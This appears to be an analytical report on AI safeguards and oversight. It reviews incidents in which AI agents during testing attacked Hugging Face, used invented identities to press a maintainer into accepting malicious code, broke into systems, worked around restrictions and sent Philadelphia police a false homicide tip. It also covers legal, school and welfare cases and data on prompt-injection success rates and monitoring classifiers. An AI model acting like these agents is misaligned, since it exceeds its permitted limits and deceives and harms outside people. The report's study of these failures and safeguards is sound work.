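*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation based on internal emails and unnamed employees. Months before the attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. If that is accurate, a better system for passing on warnings would not have been enough, because some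 leaders received a warning and had a commercial reason to set it aside. However, the emails seem to have been about monitoring in general, not the message board.

Employees also need to feel safe raising concerns. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, colleagues who connect them with the investigation may be slower to report future problems.

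### How OpenAI found the link and what it changed

OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible a week after the attack ended, and partly by luck. An alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, responders found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after its breach. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its records. If the agents had not been active in OpenAI's network that day, the company might have continued to see itself as a customer possibly affected by the breach.

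By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding, and it has since extended that monitoring to training and evaluations. In a later replay, OpenAI found that a safeguard from its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

The most important change is probably that OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule will lead to more unnecessary pauses, and it will work only if managers accept the lost time when a release is due. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if the people alerted do not respond.

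Outsiders have examined the attack more closely than the decisions that preceded it. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, starting on the day the evaluations resumed. Their review therefore leaves out the decisions of May, June and early July, which are known mainly from OpenAI's own report.

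### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state argues that the company's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments properly and misleading the public about its safety practices. No court has ruled on these allegations.

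Because SB 53 did not cover the attack, the complaint relies on a general ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. This is the kind of flexibility Bennett Moses describes, though the law was applied only after the damage had occurred.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. The complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size the order and the loss of profits would probably matter more.

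According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged the 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, anyone studying OpenAI's published cases would see about a third of those the company had acknowledged, and could not know whether they were typical. The state also says OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

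OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who pointed to the detailed reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI is right that others have had similar problems, as tests by the British government and Anthropic show. That is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI ignored its own warnings, which depends on what its staff knew and did.

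### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Following its standard practice, it had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some of the agents turned their attention to real people and organisations.

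In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and the agent used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so this was mostly a near miss.

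The maintainer succeeded where most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts failed, but their situations differed. The project's code would not change until somebody approved it, so doing nothing was safe. The request also came from strangers, whom maintainers have good reason to distrust, while Anthropic's testers were approving the actions of an agent working for them. The maintainer was also protecting a real project. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this reviewer had the power to prevent the harm, enough knowledge to recognise it and a reason to care. However, this was only one decision by one person, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

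On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the evaluation began checking within minutes. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, leaving its staff to work out the details over the following days. OpenAI's responders had done the reverse a month earlier, but AISI's staff had a clearer warning because they quickly found an attack on an outside project.

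An hour is impressive, but it is measured from the alert, which came about three days after the agents' unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI monitored its systems in general, but nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had considered the risk of internet access when its models were less capable and judged it acceptable. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI's job is to follow AI's progress, so a lack of expertise cannot be the main reason for this instance of the pacing problem. More likely, nothing forced AISI to make a new decision, because each new model had internet access by default.

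The written instructions had gaps too. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake cannot fully explain why agents went beyond their instructions, because some did so even when the instructions were correct.

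AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

AISI's report is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). These rates apply to one difficult challenge with the filters off, and some of the runs were probably not independent, because agents left instructions that later agents found and used. The rates are a reason to change how AISI runs its tests, but a poor guide to how the same models behave for ordinary customers.

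### Anthropic's search through its own records

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three previously unnoticed cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant records. The company discovered the gap in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January, which had gone unnoticed in its records for about seven months.

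It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

In all four cases, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. The same outside partner had built all the tests. An accurate description of the test environment might have led someone to add safeguards or the model to behave differently.

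Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million records cannot be meaningfully compared with AISI's nine in 43. Most of Anthropic's records probably come from work in which the model had no opportunity to affect outsiders, and Anthropic counted only break-ins, whereas AISI counted a wider range of unauthorised actions. Calculating a meaningful rate would require the number of occasions on which a model could have caused harm, which neither organisation provides.

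### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic then looked for less serious cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around fees and other restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report does not give the number of incidents or of records reviewed. Readers therefore cannot tell how common the behaviour was.

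The best-known case involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person near the scene of a killing.

Before a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, Anthropic had instructed it in writing not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A ban on form submissions would have prevented the tip if the model had followed it. More rules might not have prevented other cases in the report, because Anthropic says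 most of them involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

The police website's spam filter limited the harm by marking the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The filter was probably not designed to stop AI agents, and a more detailed or convincing tip might have got through and wasted the time of detectives investigating a real murder.

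Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) show where the time went:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the tip to its discovery by Anthropic | 18 July to 28 September | 72 |
| From the discovery to the warning to police | 28 September to 7 October | 9 |

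Nearly 90% of the delay passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A reporting limit like the EU AI Act's 15 days would not have shortened that period, because it starts only when a company learns of the incident. Anthropic told the police within nine days of learning about the tip, so it would have met the deadline. A person or an automated system would have had to check the records during the test to find the tip sooner.

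Anthropic has since shut down the testing process that produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case described in the October report. However, Anthropic already knew about those cases, and a harder test would be a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated.

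## Investigated incidents in courts and public services

AI developers have staff who can search millions of records when a model misbehaves. Law firms, school districts and city welfare offices usually depend on simpler safeguards, such as a chatbot policy or an employee who checks alerts.

### The invented citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*

In May 2025, lawyers at Butler Snow, a large American law firm, included five false citations from ChatGPT in two motions they filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The firm was defending a former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner named Frankie Johnson. The court's ruling on sanctions, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), draws on written statements and testimony from the lawyers involved.

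Butler Snow had prepared for this problem. In June 2023 its general counsel emailed every lawyer a warning that a language model's output can look well researched and still be completely wrong. The email also set a policy that lawyers needed written permission from the head of their practice group to use such a tool for research, and had to check all its results by traditional methods. The firm had a committee working on a fuller AI policy, and some of its lawyers had published articles about the dangers. The firm was not short of money either. Artigliere (2025) writes in *When AI Policies Fail* that it had received more than $40 million from the client since 2020.

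Matthew Reeves, a partner and the practice group's assistant leader, asked ChatGPT for cases that supported two routine points of procedure. He added the results to a colleague's drafts without looking any of them up. He told the court that he knew about the policy and had not followed it. He had first used ChatGPT for personal questions, such as diet and family trips, and later for background research at work.

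Two other lawyers could have caught the false citations:

| Lawyer | What he did with the drafts | Why he did not check the citations |
|---|---|---|
| William Cranford, who wrote and signed both motions | Read Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors | He did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Did not read the first motion; scanned the second and replied within about 15 minutes | Reeves had already reviewed it |

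Three lawyers could have checked ChatGPT's citations before they reached the court. If each had checked independently and missed a false citation a fifth of the time, fewer than 1% would have got through (0.2³ = 0.8%). But each assumed that somebody else had checked, so having three reviewers gave no protection. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that any of the text came from an AI, so the failure can be explained without automation bias. The errors were also easy to find. The only case anybody could find under one of the cited names was a 1939 appeal about a traffic offence, and Johnson's lawyers reported the false citations eight days after the first motion.

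The policy controlled the use of a tool, but colleagues could not see whether Reeves had used it, and better compliance training might not fix that weakness. Lunsford, whose permission Reeves needed, said he had never received a request. After the incident, Butler Snow said it would require lawyers to confirm that every citation in a court filing exists, is accurate and is relevant. This rule is better because it applies whether or not anybody admits to using AI. It still depends on somebody doing the checks, and Cranford already had a duty to check what he signed.

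The firm paid for an outside review in which 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving the same legal team. They found no other invented citations. This could mean either that the policy had worked until then or that the team had rarely used ChatGPT to find cases.

The policy protected Butler Snow from a penalty. Judge Anna Manasco released the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct, although its precautions had not protected Johnson or the court.

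### Why earlier fines had not deterred lawyers

Other courts had mostly fined lawyers between $500 and $5,000 for similar conduct. Judge Manasco considered these fines too small, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Fines also have little effect when clients do not mind the conduct, and the Alabama attorney general's office had told the court that Lunsford was still its preferred lawyer. The judge publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. The three lawyers also had to send the ruling to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases.

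The judge had to rely on the court's general power to discipline lawyers because the written rules left a gap. The main federal rule against unfounded legal claims does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, such as these. Alabama's rule against misleading a court covers only statements that a lawyer knows to be false, and none of the three lawyers had checked whether the statements were true. In Bennett Moses's terms, the rules covered too little, and the judge filled the gap only after the event.

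Her argument about deterrence is weaker than it sounds, because courts see only the lawyers whom fines failed to deter. If lawyers tripled their use of AI and fines halved the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations, the number of cases would still rise by 50%. The better argument rests on these three lawyers, who had good research tools, repeated warnings and much to lose.

The best-known count of court cases involving AI-invented material is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). This total doesn't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many court filings people have drafted with AI. The count is also incomplete, because a case normally enters the database only if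 a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. False citations that no judge or opponent noticed are therefore missing. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

The database also provides little information about policies at law firms. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people who represent themselves. Of 50 entries that Charlotin dated between 4 and 17 November 2025, about three fifths concerned people without a lawyer, and the rest concerned lawyers, except for an expert witness in Germany and a judge in Colombia. People without lawyers have no licence to practise, so a court cannot deter them by threatening it.

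The count of AI hallucination cases rose from 149 in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, a period that includes Judge Manasco's sanctions ruling. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) casts doubt on better detection as the explanation, because better searching would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point about searches of old rulings, but it does not rule out that judges became more alert, because a false citation that a judge missed in 2023 left no ruling to find.

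In 2026 the quarterly figures fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 recorded in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, much of the improvement came from the technology and less of it from firms' policies and judges' penalties. Better models can still leave other problems. Hicks describes AI-written arguments that subtly hurt the client, which are harder to catch than a case that does not exist.

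### The gun alert in Baltimore County

Unlike in the Alabama case, where nobody checked the AI's output, the people responsible at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, checked it and reached the right conclusion. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting for a ride home from football practice with a bag of Doritos, according to the legal advocacy group Public Justice (2025). Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school's security camera images for guns, raised an alert. Police later held Allen and other students at gunpoint and handcuffed him.

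Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
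| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrived |

Only trained staff in the district's safety department had the authority to validate or cancel an alert. If they validated it, they would notify the police. If they cancelled it, nobody was supposed to take further action. Principals received the same messages for information only, but nothing prevented a principal from calling a police officer.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quotes the report. The principal had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that text only after police had cleared the school grounds.

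The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before it switched Omnilert on. It relied on this training as a safeguard, but investigators received no attendance logs and could not verify that the training had taken place. The missing logs do not prove that the principal was untrained. Investigators also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the system and had given no individual training.

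By the measure of catch rate, this was a success. The reviewers saw the false alarm, recognised it, had the authority to cancel it and did so within two minutes. But a catch rate assumes that the reviewer's decision controls what happens next. When other people can act on the original alert, the chain needs another link:

P(false alarm stopped) = catch rate × P(everyone who could act on the alert learns that it is cancelled)

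Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. If each recipient had a 98% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 would notice would be 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. With three recipients, it would be 94%. The 98% is invented, and most people who missed a cancellation would not call the police, but the calculation shows why the Inspector General asked the district to review how many people receive alerts.

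The local police precinct sent officers even though one of the department's own officials had helped to cancel the alert and ten of its staff were on the list of recipients. By then the incident was being reported as a suspicious person with a weapon, and apparently nobody connected that report with the cancelled alert in time. The Inspector General also found that the district loses control over an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

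The review can still prevent a lot of harm over a year, even though it prevented none in this case because its correct judgement did not reach the person acting. Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Without the review, officers might have responded to far more false alarms.

The Inspector General also recommended that staff use the Omnilert app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the district train its executive staff and the police twice a year. The district has retrained all its administrators. Training alone is unreliable because people must remember a procedure when they believe that a child has a gun. The district could instead send alerts to principals only after the safety staff validate them. In a real emergency, this would delay the alert to a principal by a minute or two, judging by how long the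 review took at Kenwood. Alternatively, police could check with the safety department before they send officers.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part in the alert and doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students. The Inspector General found no bias in the software, explaining that it does not consider race and had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. But software that ignores race can still raise more false alarms about one group, so comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a firmer test. The finding also does not address whether race affected the principal's decision.

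GovTech reported that the district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and that the company called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. That may be true of the software, but it is a poor defence of the whole arrangement, which included the text messages, the list of recipients and the people who read them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

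Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, and tried to find the system's faults before adopting it. According to its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, on Overheid.nl, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data, and an employee of the city's enforcement department checked the applications it flagged. This public documentation and human review were in place before Smart Check processed a live application, and the city had also tested the model for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

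The city also sought outside advice, but some of it came late. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, had advised Amsterdam informally for almost two years when he learned in February 2023 that the city planned to assess every welfare application with an algorithm. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that he was shocked. The pilot began two months later. The Pulitzer Center reports that a team of fraud investigators and data scientists had by then spent years on the project. That would have made an objection to the whole idea hard to accept.

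The pilot ran from April to August 2023. The city wanted Smart Check to detect more unlawful applications with fewer false positives and less bias, and to make decisions easier to explain. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the city could not determine whether the model discriminated.

The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, then Dutch nationals and women after the developers reweighted the training data (made some past cases count more than others). This is a second-hand account on a technology blog, and the city's own conclusion is more cautious. Both could be right if the bias seemed to change direction but the numbers were too small to be sure.

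A small pilot can easily leave that question open. The usual measure is the share of honest applicants in each group whom the model flags:

false-positive rate = honest applicants flagged ÷ all honest applicants in the group

Suppose a pilot includes 200 honest Dutch applicants and 200 honest applicants of other nationalities, and the model flags 20 of the first group (10%) and 14 of the second (7%). The difference is 3 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 8.5, so the model might be biased against either group or neither. Measuring bias is harder in practice, because the city cannot know which unflagged applicants are honest without investigating some of them.

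The earlier tests also could not have shown whether the model would be fair to new applicants. Developers who correct a model using past cases can make it look fair on those cases, but new applicants may differ from old ones. The past cases also reflect whom staff chose to investigate. A pilot shows how the model treats people whose applications were not used to build it.

Amsterdam's decision to abandon the project can reasonably be called a success of governance. The city had set out in advance to reduce bias, and it stopped when it could not show that it had done so. Other authorities had done much less. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam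 also stopped despite enthusiasm inside the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed the early results had vindicated the team's approach.

There is also a fairly good case that the project was a waste. The city spent years on a system it never adopted, and it used the model on real applicants before it could say whether the model was fair. Stopping may even have harmed people. If Smart Check really produced fewer false positives, going back to the old method, which may also be biased, meant investigating more honest people.

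The disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. If a new system must be shown to be fair before anyone uses it, Amsterdam was right to stop. If it only has to be better than the method it replaces, the city should have tested both for bias in the same way and kept the better one. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, raise the broader question of whether such programs can ever be fair.

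### Where the chain broke and where it held

| Case | Safeguard on paper | What happened to it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Permission to use AI, full checks of its output, and three lawyers on the filing | One lawyer ignored the policy and the other two did not check | The false citations reached the court, and the opposing side found them |
| Baltimore County | Trained staff who could cancel an alert | They cancelled it correctly, but the principal missed the message | Armed police detained students |
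| Amsterdam | Documentation, a human check, a bias test and a pilot | The pilot left the question of bias open | The city stopped before full use |

The different outcomes seem to have depended more on what happened when nobody intervened than on the number of safeguards. Butler Snow had plenty of safeguards, but a motion still went to court unless one of the lawyers objected. Similarly, an alert still alarmed anyone who had not seen that it was cancelled. In Amsterdam, the pilot had an end date, and the city had said in the public register that it would then decide whether the new method was better for residents. Continuing therefore required a decision, and the people making it had the pilot's results.

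Amsterdam also had more time than the others. It could spend months evaluating a pilot because it already had a way to process applications. A principal who believes a student has a gun cannot wait for an evaluation, so a school has to build a pause into the way it sends alerts. A law firm's time pressure falls between the two, since it works to deadlines but can look up five citations in minutes.

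## Evidence on which combinations of safeguards prevent harm

Most organisations use several safeguards together, but few studies compare different combinations. The most reliable studies assign people or cases at random, and only one of those followed real patients. Tests that run the same AI system with and without a safeguard are the next most reliable. Comparisons between organisations or users that chose their own safeguards are the weakest evidence, because these groups may also differ in other ways.

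### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or AI-supported screening. The AI scored each scan for risk. Scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

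| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the closest of the three outcomes to actual harm. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was what it was designed to do.

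The improvement in detection is more certain, but its value to patients is harder to judge. The published rates imply how many cancers each method found:

cancers found at screening = interval cancers × share found ÷ (1 − share found)

Radiologists using AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. That is about 1.4 more per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused symptoms. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but they did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

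Using AI seems to add few false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not.

This arrangement is very different from asking a person to approve an AI's output. At least one radiologist read every scan, so no woman got a clear result just because nobody objected to the AI's opinion. The AI assigned a second reading to the scans most likely to show cancer, whereas approval prompts require the same attention for harmless and disastrous commands. The radiologists also kept reading scans themselves, which should protect the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

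The trial tested whether AI improves radiologists' work. It had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed or test the assumption behind most rules on human oversight, which is that a human improves the AI's work. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's risk scores from the effect of its help in finding suspicious areas.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

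An organisation can go further and let the AI decide the cases it is confident about. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with a task in which online participants classified statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

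If *x* is the AI's probability that a statement is true, then:

accuracy if the AI decides alone = the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*

At *x* = 0.9, following the AI gives the right answer 90% of the time. A person should decide only if people who have seen *x* are right more often than that. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and they were more accurate than the AI only when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where following the AI was no better than guessing, people were right 62% of the time.

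In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements in random order. The table adds the accuracy of the AI alone for comparison.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who saw the probability reduced to three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
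| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

Having a person decide every case with the AI's help was slightly worse than leaving every case to the AI. Sending people only the uncertain cases was better than either, and it reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability in those cases made no significant difference. The benefit came from people deciding the cases where the AI was weak, and little of it came from people and the AI working on a case together.

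People lost accuracy on the AI's confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. In the first stage, 16% of the statements that participants rated as certainly true were false. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. Selective review avoids both problems. It also weakens the contracting paradox, because errors are common among the cases that reach a person, which makes checking them worth the effort.

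The method depends on the AI's confidence reflecting how likely it is to be wrong. Reviewers don't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so an organisation would still need to check a random sample of the confident cases. The experiment also counted every error equally, but a hospital might want a doctor to look at a case with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, even if the doctor would be right less often than the AI.

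The human contribution may also shrink as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They based this estimate on the earlier participants' behaviour and did not rerun the experiment.

### Agents with and without an automatic check

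Tests of AI agents can compare the same model with and without a safeguard, which rules out differences between users. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks ten times each. In each attack, the material the agent read contained hidden malicious instructions. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or data theft.

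OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the malicious instructions in 19.03% of the attacks when it had full access to the computer, and in 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. If the two modes were otherwise alike, the reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would have succeeded. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but their average success rate without it was only 0.09%. Auto mode's check could add little protection because the models already ignored nearly all the malicious instructions.

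Anthropic paid for this comparison, and the results favored it. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The reduction within OpenAI's model is still useful evidence, since Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how well a competitor's safeguard works.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task, using the kind of hacking evaluation that led to the incident. When OpenAI replaced the simpler research instructions and software with those from its commercial coding product, the rate fell to less than 1% of the baseline rate. The product's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, so this is some evidence that written policies can prevent harm when an AI reads them. However, the results are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the instructions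 and software together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unclear.

### What a person adds to a classifier

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did not include a group protected by both human approval and the classifier. But every command went to both, so the published counts show what the two would have caught together:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
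| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%. Adding the testers brings the total to 943, or 89.6%. The gain from any second check is:

gain = P(first check misses) × P(second check catches, first having missed)

Here that is 11.0% × 5.2%, or about 0.6 percentage points. In return, a person would have to read every prompt.

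The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. The commands the classifier missed probably looked harmless to people too.

Even if the checks had failed independently, the combined catch rate would have risen only to 90.5%, because the testers caught so little. The order in which a company adds the checks also changes how useful each one appears. A company that relies on human approval would raise its catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6% by adding the classifier, while one that already has the classifier would gain almost nothing by adding approval prompts.

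This calculation assumes that people and software behave the same together as they did separately. People who knew that a classifier was checking might pay even less attention. Or they might do much better if they saw only the few commands the classifier was unsure about, as the fact-checkers did. Auto mode already moves slightly in that direction by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's post gives no catch rate for people after that switch, which would be more relevant to its current product than the 13.6%.

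### Why layers must fail on different cases

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same errors. Their individual accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how many errors they will miss together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) applies this principle to doctors who work with language models.

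Engineers learned long ago not to assume that failures are independent. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran a million tests on each of 27 separately developed versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and they cause failures even in programs that are otherwise unalike.

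The paper proposes that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases. Doctors record a diagnosis before they see the model's, the model works from the same information, and experts judge both. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor's overall error rate is then 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%:

expected shared errors if independent = 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%

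The observed 1.5% is about twice that. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example limit, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate.

That limit seems too strict. In their example, the errors that remain could fall from 9.5% to 1.5% if somebody resolved every disagreement correctly, even though the failures overlap. The ratio can also make a weak check look good. Anthropic's testers and classifier both missed 110 commands, only 1.1 times the expected number, yet the testers added almost nothing. Amoei and colleagues also require the model to be accurate enough, and a check as weak as the testers would fail a similar requirement. A more direct measure would be the share of the first check's misses that the second one catches.

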